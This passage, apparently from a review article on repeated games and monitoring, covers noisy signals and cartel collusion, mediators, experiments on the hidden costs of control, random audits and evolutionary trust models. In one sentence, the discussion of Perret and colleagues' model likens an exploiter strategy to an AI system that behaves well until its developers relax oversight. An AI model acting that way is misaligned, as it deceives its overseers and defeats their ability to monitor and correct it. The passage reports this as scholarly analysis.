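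In one version of the business, a long-term contract brings in steady revenue, and the only signals are costly breakdowns and complaints. These occur 0.25 times a month if both partners work and 3.25 times if one shirks. Partners can punish when a breakdown occurs. A breakdown in any short period is 13 times as likely if one partner shirks, so false alarms reduce each partner's payoff by 2/(13 − 1), or about 0.17, to 1.83. Checking hourly instead of daily makes little difference, because a shorter period lowers the probability of a breakdown in the same proportion whether or not someone shirks. If breakdowns happened only when someone shirked, there would be no false alarms and no loss.

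In another version, the partners compete for large clients and the signals are successful sales. They make 8 a month if both work and 5 if one shirks. A sale is no reason to punish anyone, so the partners have to punish when no sale occurs. That is strong evidence over a month, because a month without a sale is about 20 times likelier if one partner shirked. Over a fifth of a month, it is only 1.8 times likelier. If sales arrive independently and the partners are very patient, the formula gives these results:

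| Time between decisions | l, for a period without a sale | Cost of false alarms | Payoff per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 20.1 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Half a month | 4.5 | 0.57 | 1.43 |
| A fifth of a month | 1.8 | 2.43 | 0 |

If the partners review sales every fifth of a month, they lose more from punishing each other than they could gain by working. With hourly reviews, they would have to punish each other constantly, because an hour without a sale is normal even when both work hard. This result assumes that the partners always either both work or both shirk. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that sales can still support some cooperation if the partners are willing to take on unequal shares of the work.

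### When information arrives as continuous noise

Some information comes as a quantity that fluctuates all the time, rather than on a schedule or as sudden events. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), Sannikov and Skrzypacz considered two firms that sell identical goods and want to restrict output to keep the price up. Each firm sees the market price, which depends on their total output and on random shocks, but not the other firm's output. The paper proves that as the time between output decisions shrinks to zero, the most the firms can earn falls to what they would earn by competing.

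In a numerical example, the price averages 0.5 when the firms together produce the monopoly output. If one firm cheats in the most profitable way, the average falls to 0.375. This drop of 0.125 is easy to detect in a price averaged over a year, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. In a daily average, the standard deviation is about 0.57, nearly five times the drop, so firms that decide every day whether to start a price war are acting on very weak evidence.

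Extremely low prices are much likelier when a firm is cheating, so very patient firms can collude by starting a price war only after such prices. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that, for any fixed interval between decisions, collusion becomes nearly perfect as patience grows. If less patient firms used this rule, they would cheat, because the loss from a price war is limited and one day of cheating would add almost nothing to the chance of triggering one. They have to set the cutoff price high enough that ordinary bad luck often triggers a price war.

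Shorter periods make this worse. Suppose the firms go from making decisions weekly to making them every minute, so that each period is about 10,000 times shorter. The profit from one period of collusion and the gain from one period of cheating both shrink 10,000-fold, but the effect of cheating on the price, relative to the noise, shrinks only 100-fold. If the firms use a test just strong enough to deter cheating, the probability of a false alarm in each period falls a few hundredfold at most. The expected loss from false alarms therefore becomes dozens of times larger relative to the profits from collusion. As the periods shrink further, that loss exceeds any possible gain from colluding.

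The damage appears well before that limit. Each firm earns 0.111 by competing and would earn 0.125 by splitting the monopoly profit equally. If the annual interest rate is 10% and firms set output 100 times a year, Sannikov and Skrzypacz calculate that each can earn at most 0.113, so collusion achieves at most about an eighth of the possible gain. Setting output very rarely also hurts collusion, because a firm that cheats can profit for years before anyone responds. The best interval is therefore somewhere in between.

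The impossibility result extends beyond cartels. Sannikov and Skrzypacz derive it for business partners who see only their joint profits, and *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) reports an extension to joint projects that change as work progresses. But the result depends on the kind of noise. If cheating makes prices more erratic as well as lower, false alarms do much less harm, because firms can measure volatility precisely from a short run of data. In *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) studied signals that add up many small events, such as individual sales. They found that the limit as signals become more frequent depends on the probability distribution of those events and on how many go into each signal, even when the totals look like the same continuous noise.

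### Finding the culprit

Price wars hurt both firms, so they would prefer to make a cheating firm compensate the other. A false alarm would then only move money between them. This fails when the firms sell identical goods, because a low price could equally result from either firm cheating. If firm 1 pays firm 2 whenever the price is low, firm 1 has a reason to hold back its output, but firm 2 has a new reason to expand its own and collect the payment. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that side payments do not restore collusion, except in special cases such as when firms already produce at full capacity and so cannot expand.

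Their 2010 paper generalises the point. When players act very often, sudden events can support either joint punishment or transfers from one player to another, but continuous information can support only transfers. In the partnership example, the partners can share at most 3 points when revenue arrives in a continuous stream, because they cannot enforce joint effort. They could share 3.67 in the version with breakdowns, and 4 if they saw each other's work.

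Real cartels have tried to identify cheats. Makers of the amino acid lysine first agreed on a target price and watched the market. When the price fell, European executives blamed the American firm ADM, which was in fact overproducing, but its representative replied that one could point a lot of fingers. The cartel then had its trade association collect each member's output every month, and a firm that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less. This fits the theory, but the cartel introduced individual figures and monthly totals together, so their separate effects are unclear. A late nineteenth-century railroad cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, published its statistics weekly, but it also collected individual market shares, and firms have less to gain from delayed information if they know who did what.

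Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) find that patient players gain little from secret signals, but this result also depends on being able to identify who cheated. They name the models of Abreu and colleagues and of Sannikov and Skrzypacz among the exceptions, where withholding feedback makes a large difference.

### Why not ignore the early reports?

An obvious objection is that players don't have to use the extra information. Players who receive a report every round could agree to set the reports aside until they have five, then act as if all five had arrived together.

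But the players would see the early reports while they still had decisions to make. Under the five-round rule, players punish only if all five reports are bad. Three times out of four, the first report is good, so nothing later in the block can lead to punishment, and each player gains by defecting in the remaining four rounds. Rahman argues in *The Power of Communication* that block punishments in general stop working once players can see the signals as they arrive.

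A rule based on an average is less brittle but has the same weakness. Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider two firms that can change output every week but agree to judge each other on the average price over each fortnight. A firm can safely overproduce in the second week if the first week's price was high, but will want to cut back if it was low, to avoid a price war. Each firm therefore has more reason to overproduce in the first week, especially because it expects its rival to bear part of the cost of the correction. A lone decision-maker would benefit from being able to adjust halfway through, but the agreement between rivals collapses because each expects the other to help with the correction.

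A delay therefore helps only if players cannot bypass it. An intermediary may hold the figures back, contracts may fix output for a quarter, or the players may be physically unable to react faster. A promise to ignore early reports does not have the same effect, because each player would want to break it as soon as a report arrived.

### Watching constantly and keeping the score secret

Rahman found a way to delay judgement while everyone still sees the prices. His scheme uses a mediator, which could be a machine. In each period, the mediator privately tells each firm how much to produce, usually half the monopoly output but occasionally more or less. The mediator also keeps a secret score for each firm, which moves up or down at random with odds that depend on the latest price and on the instructions to both firms.

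The mediator chooses these odds so that a firm's score stays flat on average while the firm obeys and rises on average if it disobeys. A firm that sees a high price cannot tell whether its score went up or down, because it does not know what the mediator told its rival. It therefore never feels safe to cheat, whereas under the five-round rule it would after a good report. At the end of the block, the mediator reveals the instructions and punishes any firm whose score has passed a threshold. If the firms are patient enough, they can come close to full collusion even when they can change output almost continuously.

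Rahman's scheme monitors as often as possible, since the mediator uses every price, but it keeps the players from working out where they stand. In Abreu and colleagues' model, the harm likewise comes from players responding to each noisy report, not from collecting the reports.

*The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree* (Rahman, 2014) extends the idea to the prisoner's dilemma with a continuous public signal. With a mediator, players who are patient enough can sustain almost full cooperation unless the signal behaves the same way no matter how many of them cooperate. In some cases the mediator does not need to wait until the end of a block. It sometimes tells one player to defect and uses those rounds to test the other. If the signal then goes up, the player told to cooperate gains at the other's expense, and if it goes down, he loses. Because the reward and the penalty are transfers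 between the players, the pair loses nothing to false alarms. This version works only if one player's cooperation improves the signal even when the other defects, which is not the case in Evdokimov and Rahman's game.

In Rahman's equilibria, the mediator has to ask firms to overproduce now and then, so a cartel can be effective even when members undercut one another and nobody retaliates. Antitrust lawyers sometimes cite such episodes to argue that a cartel cannot have been effective.

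The cartel scheme requires firms to trust the mediator to keep the scores secret and carry out the punishments, and it cannot deter arbitrarily small deviations. If the price falls linearly as output rises, as in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's numerical example, the mediator also cannot construct a score that stays level for an obedient firm and rises after every deviation.

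## The case that monitoring displaces willing cooperation

Noisy reports lead partners to punish each other by mistake, but monitoring can also backfire when nobody makes a mistake. Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, argued that an employer and an employee often have a "psychological contract", an unwritten understanding that goes beyond pay. An employee who believes in that understanding takes closer supervision as a sign of distrust and works less hard. Becker's train passenger, by contrast, has no feelings about the inspector and responds only to the fine.

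Frey accepted that monitoring also disciplines people, so it can raise or lower effort. He expected the loss of goodwill to outweigh the discipline in personal relationships, and the reverse in abstract relationships such as those in a competitive market. For example, a shop owner who starts counting the till after every shift may offend an assistant she has known for ten years, while temporary staff in a large warehouse might not mind a scanner at the exit.

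### Why a check might cost goodwill

Distrust can lower effort even if nobody takes offence. *Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2007) models an agent who feels guilty if he gives less than he thinks his employer expects. His guilt over each point he withholds at least offsets the benefit of keeping it, so he gives exactly what he thinks she expects. Suppose he thinks she expects 30 points of effort if she leaves him alone and 10 if she controls him. He then gives 20 points less when she controls him, only because he thinks she expects less.

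People may also dislike losing their freedom to choose, whatever the employer's motive. Psychologists have argued that rewards can make a task less appealing by weakening people's sense that they are acting of their own accord, and checks might do the same. If so, a check would reduce willing cooperation as much when an impersonal rule requires it as when a suspicious boss orders it.

Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs of Incentive Schemes*, suggests that checking on workers can make some of them less cooperative by changing what they believe about everyone else. An experienced employer knows better than a newcomer how many people shirk, so if she decides to check, the newcomer can infer that shirking is common. In Sliwka's model, some people are always fair, some are always selfish, and conformists are fair only if they believe that most others are.

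Suppose that fair employees give 40 points of effort with or without control, selfish ones give as little as they can, and control forces everyone to give at least 10. Of 100 employees, 15 are conformists. The averages for two employers, one with mostly fair staff and one with mostly selfish staff, are then:

| The other 85 employees | Employer trusts, and conformists turn fair | Employer controls, and conformists turn selfish |
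|---|---|---|
| 68 fair, 17 selfish | 33.2 | 30.4 |
| 17 fair, 68 selfish | 12.8 | 15.1 |

The employer with mostly fair staff does better by trusting them, while the other employer does better by controlling hers, so conformists are right to treat trust as a reliable sign that most people are fair. This works only if conformists are neither too rare nor too common. With only 5 conformists, even the first employer would choose control. With 30, the second employer would gain by pretending to trust her staff, so conformists could no longer learn anything from being trusted.

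Comparing the two workplaces in this example would exaggerate the effect of control. Average effort is 33.2 without control and 15.1 with it, but most of that gap exists because the second employer had more selfish staff to begin with. If the first employer introduced control, her average would fall by only 2.8 points.

Sliwka notes that control can even strengthen a norm if it changes who stays in the job. If 60 of the second employer's 68 selfish employees resigned because of the control, 17 of the remaining 25 non-conformists would be fair. Conformists who copy their colleagues, rather than people in general, would then become fair too. This works only if the fair employees do not dislike the control enough to leave.

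*Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?* (2013) reports an experiment on whether employers' choices reveal social norms. Before choosing a contract, some employers learned how other workers had behaved. When these informed employers chose a fixed wage, workers put in nearly 50% more effort than when uninformed employers chose the same wage. The workers apparently took the informed employers' choice as evidence of how people normally behave. However, the experiment compared pay contracts and did not involve monitoring.

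Esteem is another possible reason. People often behave well because they want others to think well of them, but they care more about some people's opinions than others'. In Ellingsen and Johannesson's model in *Pride and Prejudice* (2008), controls lower morale because they suggest that the principal is not worth impressing. An earlier version of the paper explains that an agent takes more pride in being thought generous if he believes that the person who thinks so is generous too. Control may also make good behaviour less impressive. An employee who arrives on time every day gets less credit for it if a time clock would have caught her arriving late.

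A worker may also take monitoring as bad news about the work itself. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) considered a principal who knows more than the agent about how pleasant a task is, or how good the agent is likely to be at it. Suppose half of the assignments in an office are dull, and the manager closely supervises 80% of the dull ones but only 20% of the interesting ones. A trainee who is closely supervised should raise his estimate that his assignment is dull from 50% to 80%. If the manager supervised every assignment equally closely, the trainee would learn nothing about his assignment from being supervised.

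Bénabou and Tirole conclude that incentives and controls reduce motivation in this way only under certain conditions. The principal must know something that the agent does not, which is more likely in education or a new occupation than in a standardised job. She must also be more inclined to use control when what she knows is bad news for the agent. If she instead supervises most closely the assignments she considers most promising, close supervision is good news and the agent's motivation rises.

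On this account, people may remain less willing to cooperate after monitoring ends. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, who paid some students to work on an interesting puzzle and left others unpaid. In a later free period when nobody was paid, the previously paid students spent less time on the puzzle than the others. Monitoring could have a similar lasting effect if people had concluded that nobody would do the work unwatched.

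### When light monitoring is worst

Under these explanations, monitoring can reduce goodwill while increasing deterrence, so total cooperation depends on how quickly each responds to monitoring. Suppose that 60 of 100 agents cooperate unasked, and that any monitoring makes 20 of them withdraw their goodwill and respond only to the risk of a penalty. As with Becker's passenger, that risk has no effect until the chance of a check passes 0.2, at which point it deters everyone. Some of the agents' work, such as being patient with a difficult customer, cannot be checked.

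| | No checks | Check 1 action in 10 | Check 1 action in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who cooperate in work that is open to checks | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Agents who cooperate in work that nobody can check | 60 | 40 | 40 |

As monitoring increases, cooperation in the checkable work falls from 60 to 40 and then rises to 100, so light monitoring produces less cooperation than either none or a lot. A real case like this would refute the claim that more monitoring always increases cooperation, at least where "more" means more intense.

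Managers could easily misread such a situation if they saw only part of the curve. One who had never checked anyone would see cooperation fall after the first few checks, and might conclude that monitoring does not work. Another who cut back from checking one action in four to one in ten would see cooperation fall from 100 to 40, and might decide that her staff needed constant watching.

The best level of monitoring depends on how much the uncheckable work matters. If both kinds of work are equally valuable, heavy monitoring is best, with a total of 140 against 120 for no monitoring. It gains 40 cooperators in the checkable work and loses 20 in the uncheckable work, so no monitoring is better only if the uncheckable work is worth more than twice as much. A school might reasonably think that it is, if an inspector can check that teachers turn up but not that they care about their pupils.

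Stopping the checks would not necessarily undo the damage. If the 20 offended agents never regained their goodwill, 40 agents would cooperate instead of 60.

A middle level of monitoring is best, giving an inverted U, only if the order is reversed, so that deterrence comes early and goodwill survives until monitoring becomes intrusive. Suppose that checking one action in four offends nobody, but checking every action destroys the goodwill of all 60 willing cooperators. The total of both kinds of work is then 120 with no checks, 160 when one action in four is checked, and 100 when every action is checked.

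In that example, the whole decline comes from the work that nobody can check. Cooperation in the checkable work stays at 100 because people who lose their goodwill still cooperate to avoid the penalty. It would fall only if some people could gain more by cheating than they would lose to the penalty. For instance, if 20 of the willing cooperators could gain more than the fine of 50, they would cheat once their goodwill was gone, even though they were certain to be fined, and checkable cooperation would drop from 100 to 80.

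So the shape of the curve depends on whether goodwill falls at the first check or only under heavy monitoring. Frey's argument and the models above explain why goodwill might fall, but not at what level of monitoring.

### A minimum that backfired

The best-known evidence for displacement comes from a laboratory game in Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). An agent started with 120 points and a principal with none. The agent could give the principal any number of points, and the experimenters doubled each one, so a transfer of 40 left both players with 80. Before the agent chose, the principal decided whether to require a minimum transfer of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. The players played together only once and never learned each other's identity.

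A selfish agent would transfer nothing if free and exactly the minimum if not. A fair-minded agent who wanted to split the money equally would transfer 40 either way. Against any mixture of these two types, a principal can only gain by imposing the minimum. But Falk and Kosfeld found that agents transferred less on average when principals did so:

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average transfer if she left the agent free | Average transfer if she imposed the minimum |
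|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Most agents transferred less when the principal set a minimum. With a 5-point minimum, the principal earned about half of what she could have earned by leaving the agent free. The loss was much smaller with a 20-point minimum, which forced selfish agents to give a substantial amount. A 40-point minimum would have guaranteed her more than she earned on average in any of these cases. As in the numerical example, weak control did the most harm, because it offended people without forcing them to give much.

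Many of the agents who reacted badly said afterwards that they felt distrusted and disliked the limit on their choice. Sliwka doubts that personal distrust explains the result, because a principal who did not know her agent could not have distrusted him personally. She could only have revealed her opinion of the participants in general, which is what his own model requires. He raises the same objection to the esteem explanation. The agents' comments do not show which explanation is right, since someone who hears that people in general are untrustworthy may well feel distrusted too.

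Bénabou and Tirole's explanation fits this game poorly because transferring points is neither difficult nor dull, and the agent already knows everything the principal knows about it.

A minimum requirement differs from monitoring, however, because it removes the agent's least generous options and gathers no information. In this game the principal learned what the agent had transferred whether or not she imposed the minimum, and she could not penalise him afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that a sign of distrust can reduce voluntary effort, but it cannot show how effort changes as checks become more frequent. A check might offend people less than a minimum does, because it leaves them free to choose, or more, because someone is watching them. Experiments that vary monitoring intensity, and evidence from real workplaces, bear more directly on how monitoring affects effort.

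### Smaller costs in later experiments

Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the 5-point and 10-point versions four times, with a total of 476 participants, in *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012). They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to outweigh what the principal gained by setting a minimum. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

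Control can have hidden costs even when it does no harm overall. Suppose one agent would transfer nothing if free and another would transfer 40, but both transfer 10 under control. Control raises the first agent's transfer by 10 points and lowers the second's by 30. Schnedler and Vadovic call the gain the direct effect of control, and any loss beyond it a hidden cost.

In a repeat of the 10-point game in Mannheim, each agent said what he would do with and without control, so the two effects could be measured separately. The direct effect added 8.3 points to the average transfer and the hidden cost took away 6.9. Control's net gain of 1.4 points was too small to distinguish from zero. About 37% of agents gave less under control than without it, and 18% cut their transfers by 10 points or more.

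Schnedler and Vadovic's experiment and the four repetitions support the view that control reduces some people's willing cooperation. They give much less support to the stronger view that control usually leaves the principal worse off. The overall result also depends on who takes part, because requiring a minimum helps the principal most when many people would otherwise give nothing and hurts most when many would have been generous.

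A larger body of evidence concerns pay, which some theories predict will displace willing effort in the same way. Cala, Havranek and colleagues, in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, collected 1,568 estimates from economics experiments and corrected them for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. In field experiments, the corrected effect of financial incentives on performance was zero or tiny. This counts against large effects in either direction, although an average near zero could conceal gains in some people that cancel losses in others. The result does not show what monitoring would do without a change in pay.

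### Control that people accept

Employers who monitor their staff usually give reasons for it. Schnedler and Vadovic quote Verizon's 2001 code of conduct, in which the American telephone company reserved the right to read employees' e-mail and search their desks, lockers and bags. Verizon said this protected employees and company assets, and the policy applied to everyone. Schnedler and Vadovic conjectured that people are more likely to regard control as legitimate if it does not single anyone out, or if it protects something that already belongs to the person in control.

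They tested both ideas by changing the 10-point game. In one version, there was a 50% chance that a computer program would take the agent's place and transfer as little as the rules allowed. The principal had to decide whether to impose the minimum without knowing if she faced the agent or the program, so she had a reason to impose it even if she trusted people. Only 9% of agents gave less under control, compared with 37% in the original game. The average hidden cost fell from 6.9 points to 2.1, too small to distinguish from zero.

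In the other version, the agent started with 110 points and the principal with 20. The agent could take up to 10 points from her or give her some of his own, and control prevented him from taking any. The possible final payoffs were the same as in the original game. An agent who took 10 points ended up with 120 and left her with nothing, just like one who had originally transferred nothing. But control now looked like protection against theft, and only 11% of agents gave less because of it.

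The average hidden cost disappeared in this version, but only because one participant gave everything he could under control and nothing without it. When Schnedler and Vadovic left him out, a hidden cost reappeared, though it was significantly smaller than in the original game. Each version had only about three dozen pairs, so a single participant can move the averages a good deal.

These results count against loss of autonomy as the main explanation. In terms of final payoffs, control removed the same options in all three versions, so agents who disliked losing options should have reacted the same way each time. The results fit better with explanations in which agents respond to what control reveals. When the principal might be facing a program, imposing a minimum reveals little about what he thinks of people, so neither an agent who reacts to distrust nor one of Sliwka's conformists has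 much reason to change his behaviour.

Agents' expectations may have mattered too. Principals imposed the minimum in 23 of 33 cases in the original game, in 32 of 33 when they might face a program, and in 32 of 36 when the minimum protected their own points. All 33 agents in the version with the program expected the minimum, compared with 28 of 32 in the original game. Schnedler and Vadovic suggest that agents react less to control that everyone expects because it is less informative. On that view, a company that checked every expense claim from the start would lose less goodwill than one that began checking after years of trusting its employees.

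Their theory of legitimacy is less informative than it appears. They define control as legitimate if the agent believes that the principal expects at least as much from him with control as without it. Since their guilt-averse agent always does what he thinks the principal expects, it follows almost by definition that only illegitimate control has hidden costs. Their conjecture about which kinds of control people accept is more useful, and the experiments support it.

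*Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports a similar finding from a game with a third player, an investor. The principal could limit how far the agent repaid the investor's generosity. Control had hidden costs even though the principal and the agent had the same financial interests, so control can backfire without a conflict over money. The costs were smaller when the restriction came from an impersonal rule, which fits Frey's view that discipline works best where relationships are abstract.

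## The case that occasional checks are enough

Checks can offend people, and they always take up somebody's time. Both are reasons to check as rarely as cooperation allows. Take the numerical game again. Suppose that each player checks the partner's latest choice in a random share p of rounds, learns nothing in the other rounds, and defects for good after finding a defection. Defecting once pays 20 points instead of 15. With probability p the partner notices, and the defector then earns 2 points instead of 15 in every later round, a loss worth 13δ/(1 − δ) today. Cooperating is at least as good when

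p × 13δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 5.

Checking one round in 23 at random is enough when δ = 0.9, and one in 257 when δ = 0.99. The scheduled reports discussed earlier had to come at least every 12 and 127 rounds, respectively. Random checks can be about half as frequent, even though each reveals only one choice, because a cheat who discounts the future gives more weight to the chance of an early check than a late one.

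If each check costs the player who makes it 1 point, the best results at δ = 0.9 are:

| Rounds checked | Can the players sustain cooperation? | Payoff per player after checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2.00 |
| 1 in 50 | No | 1.98 |
| 1 in 20 | Yes | 14.95 |
| 1 in 4 | Yes | 14.75 |
| Every round | Yes | 14.00 |

Cooperation never falls as checks increase, but the payoff after costs is highest at the lowest rate of checking that still deters defection. This calculation assumes that checks are accurate and that players keep checking as planned. But a player who expects the partner to cooperate would rather skip the check and save the point, as in the inspection game.

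### Auditing a large group at random

David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people could not. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents*, work out how much information a group of a given size needs to cooperate. They measure information by channel capacity, C, the most a signal can reduce uncertainty about what all the members did. They assume that everyone slips occasionally, so a member who means to cooperate sometimes appears to defect.

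If nobody ever defected by accident, an alarm that rang whenever anyone in the group defected could keep a group of any size honest. But if each member slips in 1% of rounds, the alarm stays silent in 90% of rounds for a group of ten, and in about one round in 23,000 for a group of a thousand. In the larger group, it rings in almost every round whatever any one person does.

Their first result limits how much temptation the members of a group can resist. In any equilibrium, the amount that the average member could gain by deviating is at most

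(2ū/π) × √[ δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ],

where N is the number of members, ū is the range of possible payoffs, and π is the smallest chance of any individual outcome, such as a slip. Suppose payoffs span 20 points, defecting gains 5, everyone slips at least 10% of the time, and δ is 0.99. A single yes-or-no signal has a capacity of at most 0.69 in the units of this formula. Universal cooperation is then impossible in a group of more than about 440,000. The constants in the formula are generous, so the true limit may be far lower. The formula is more useful for showing what has to grow with the group. When information per person, C/N, is very small compared with impatience, 1 − δ, cooperation fails. A market price or a pollution reading carries roughly the same amount of information for ten people as for ten thousand, so it becomes less and less adequate as the group grows.

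Random audits avoid this problem. Suppose the group checks M of its N members each round, chosen by lottery, and publishes the results. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the group can sustain almost any payoffs that improve on the one-shot equilibria if

(1 − δ) × N × log N / M

is small enough. The ratio N/M is the average number of rounds between checks on the same person, and 1/(1 − δ) is roughly the number of rounds that members care about. So the members' horizon has to be long compared with the gap between checks, multiplied by log N.

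For a group of 1,000 that audits ten members a round, the gap is 100 rounds and log N is about 6.9, so the horizon must be much longer than 690 rounds. For a group of a million that audits the same 1% of its members, the figure doubles to about 1,400 rounds. If the larger group audited only ten members a round, the figure would be about 1.4 million. These are orders of magnitude, because the theorem does not specify how small the expression must be.

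No scheme that gathers the same amount of information could do much better than random audits, because the limit on temptation applies to every kind of signal. Ignoring constant factors, random audits require at most log N times as much patience as the best possible scheme, where N is the number of people. That factor is about 7 for a thousand people and 14 for a million.

The audits deter because their consequences are large. If the group audits a member once in 100 rounds, her reward or penalty must be about 100 times as large as if it audited her every round, just as Becker's passengers face higher fines when inspectors are few. The group adds up each member's rewards and penalties over a long block of rounds and settles them in the next block. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out, but occasionally someone's running total grows too large to settle, and everyone has to abandon the plan until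 the block ends. The more members there are, the more likely this is to happen to one of them, which is where log N comes from.

The case for occasional checks depends on sanctions that fall on individuals. If a group can respond to bad news only by punishing everybody, as in a price war, the patience it needs grows almost exponentially with its size. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers, punishes individuals. It tracks each producer's sales, searches the sugar shacks of those who break the rules, and can fine them and eventually seize their farms. However, it monitors strictly, so it is better evidence for individual sanctions than for rare checks.

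Some large groups need even fewer audits. If one seller serves thousands of buyers and only the seller is tempted to cheat, checking the seller is enough.

### Checking less once a partner seems reliable

Random audits treat newcomers and long-standing members alike, but people usually check less on someone who has behaved well for a while. Perret and colleagues define trust as this reduction in monitoring. In their evolutionary model, 100 players meet in repeated games of about 50 rounds and tend to copy those who earn more. Players earn 1 point a round when both cooperate and nothing when both defect. In the main comparisons, a player loses 0.25 points for checking what a partner did.

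A tit-for-tat player copies her partner's previous move, so she spends points on a check every round. A "truster" begins the same way, but once she has seen three more cooperative moves than defections, she cooperates and checks only a quarter of the time. If a check reveals a defection, she returns to tit-for-tat permanently. Over 50 rounds without mistakes, two tit-for-tat players each spend 12.5 points on checks, while two trusters each make about 15 checks and spend 3.7 points.

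The model also includes a strategy designed to exploit trusters. A player using it cooperates until the threshold and then always defects. Perret and colleagues compare this to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. A truster who checks a quarter of the time catches this player after about four rounds of defection on average. If she checked only 4% of the time, the player would defect for about 21 rounds on average.

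Even with exploiters present, adding the two new strategies raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at every monitoring cost that Perret and colleagues tried. When checks were very expensive, players who always defected still became the most common type. The benefit was small in two milder games, the snowdrift game (where a player does better to cooperate if the partner defects) and the stag hunt (where each player does best by matching the other). There, many players cooperate unconditionally and never pay for a check. Tit-for-tat helps them get established but matters less afterwards.

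Trust helped in all three games when players sometimes defected by mistake. Between two tit-for-tat players, one mistake starts a run of retaliation, but a truster overlooks any mistake in a round she does not check. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust increased cooperation most when players made mistakes in about 2–3% of rounds.

How often trusters should check depends on the game. When the checking rate fell from 25% to 4%, cooperation rose in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt but fell in the prisoner's dilemma. So more checking reduced cooperation in two of the three games, which contradicts the claim that more monitoring always increases it. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting on a cooperator has the highest payoff and hurts the partner most, longer undetected exploitation probably outweighs what trusters save by checking less and the benefit of forgiving mistakes. Perret and colleagues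 fixed the threshold and the checking rates in advance, so they do not show which rates would evolve. Their trusters never regain trust once they have lost it. If they could, occasional mistakes would do less damage, but exploiters might regain their trust.

An overseer may also check rarely to learn more about the people being checked. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* describes a model by Ichino and Muehlheusser in which an inspector chooses light monitoring because it reveals private information. Someone who behaves well when constantly watched shows little about how he would behave otherwise.

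### Reputation under mild and stern rules

Trusters rely on what they have seen themselves, but people in larger communities often rely on reputations. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* models monitors who sell this information. One player at a time decides whether to help another at a cost to itself. Conditional cooperators help only those with a good reputation, and they buy that information from one of two competing monitors. Each monitor chooses a fee and the share of interactions to observe, and makes up the rest of its records at random. Clients indicate which monitor serves them better, and the less popular one copies its rival. The checking rate therefore evolves, whereas Perret and colleagues fixed it.

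The outcome depends on how monitors judge behaviour. If they count every refusal to help as bad, cooperation collapses, because people who refuse to help cheats lose their own good reputations. The mild and stern rules both excuse refusing to help cheats. They differ only in how they treat helping a player with a bad reputation, which counts as good under the mild rule and bad under the stern one.

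Monitors observe everything under either rule when observing is free. When it is costly, they observe less under the mild rule but not under the stern one. Even so, the stern rule produces less cooperation.

The cause is disagreement between the monitors. Suppose Ann has a good reputation with one monitor and, by mistake, a bad one with the other. Bob consults the first monitor and helps her. Under the mild rule, both monitors approve of Bob. Under the stern rule, the second monitor marks him down for helping someone it considers a cheat. The monitors now disagree about Bob too, and then about whoever helps him. As these disagreements spread, clients need very accurate information to avoid helping the wrong person, and they keep paying for close monitoring.

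The stern rule is more stable, however. It can establish cooperation from a smaller initial share of conditional cooperators, and it survives higher monitoring costs. It also outcompetes the mild rule when one monitor uses each, because the stern monitor's clients receive more help from the mild monitor's clients than they give in return. A community might therefore end up with the stern rule and its heavy monitoring even though the mild rule would give it more cooperation for less money.

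*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) reaches a related conclusion about what observers should see. In the paper, players look at a sample of a partner's past interactions. The best arrangement shows how the partner treated people who cooperated and hides how he treated people who defected, so nobody loses a good reputation for punishing defectors. This arrangement can support cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma.

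### Models in which more monitoring keeps helping

Other evolutionary models support the deterrence view. *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment* (Chen, Sasaki and Perc, 2015) models groups in which every member is fined if an inspection finds even one defector. Cooperators may then punish the defectors. In one example, five players each decide whether to contribute 1 point to a pot that is tripled and shared equally. The fine is 1 point, and each cooperator has a 50% chance of taking another point from each defector.

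Cooperation dies out in this example if the probability of inspection is below about 13%. Above that level, universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable, and the outcome depends on how many players cooperate at the start. More inspection lowers the number of initial cooperators needed for cooperation to spread. When players also occasionally change strategy at random, average cooperation rises steadily with the inspection rate.

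In *Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma*, He, Chen and Szolnoki (2018) place players on a grid, where they draw on shared resources and decide whether to replenish them. An authority fines defectors based on its own monitoring and on reports from cooperators. Cooperation rises steadily with monitoring when the authority gives its own monitoring a large weight, but hardly changes when that weight is 5% or less.

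Cooperation sometimes rises abruptly as monitoring increases. In one setting, defectors survive in clusters when the monitoring probability is 0.739 but disappear when it is 0.74. An authority that cut its checks to save money might cross such a threshold without warning. In another setting, everyone cooperates once the probability reaches 0.48, so further monitoring is wasted.

In both models, monitoring is free for the players, and inspections never report a false defection or offend anybody, so it is unsurprising that more monitoring never lowers cooperation. The models are also consistent with the view that occasional checks are enough, since an authority that paid for its inspections would want to stop adding them near the point where everyone cooperates.

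### How much agents should observe one another

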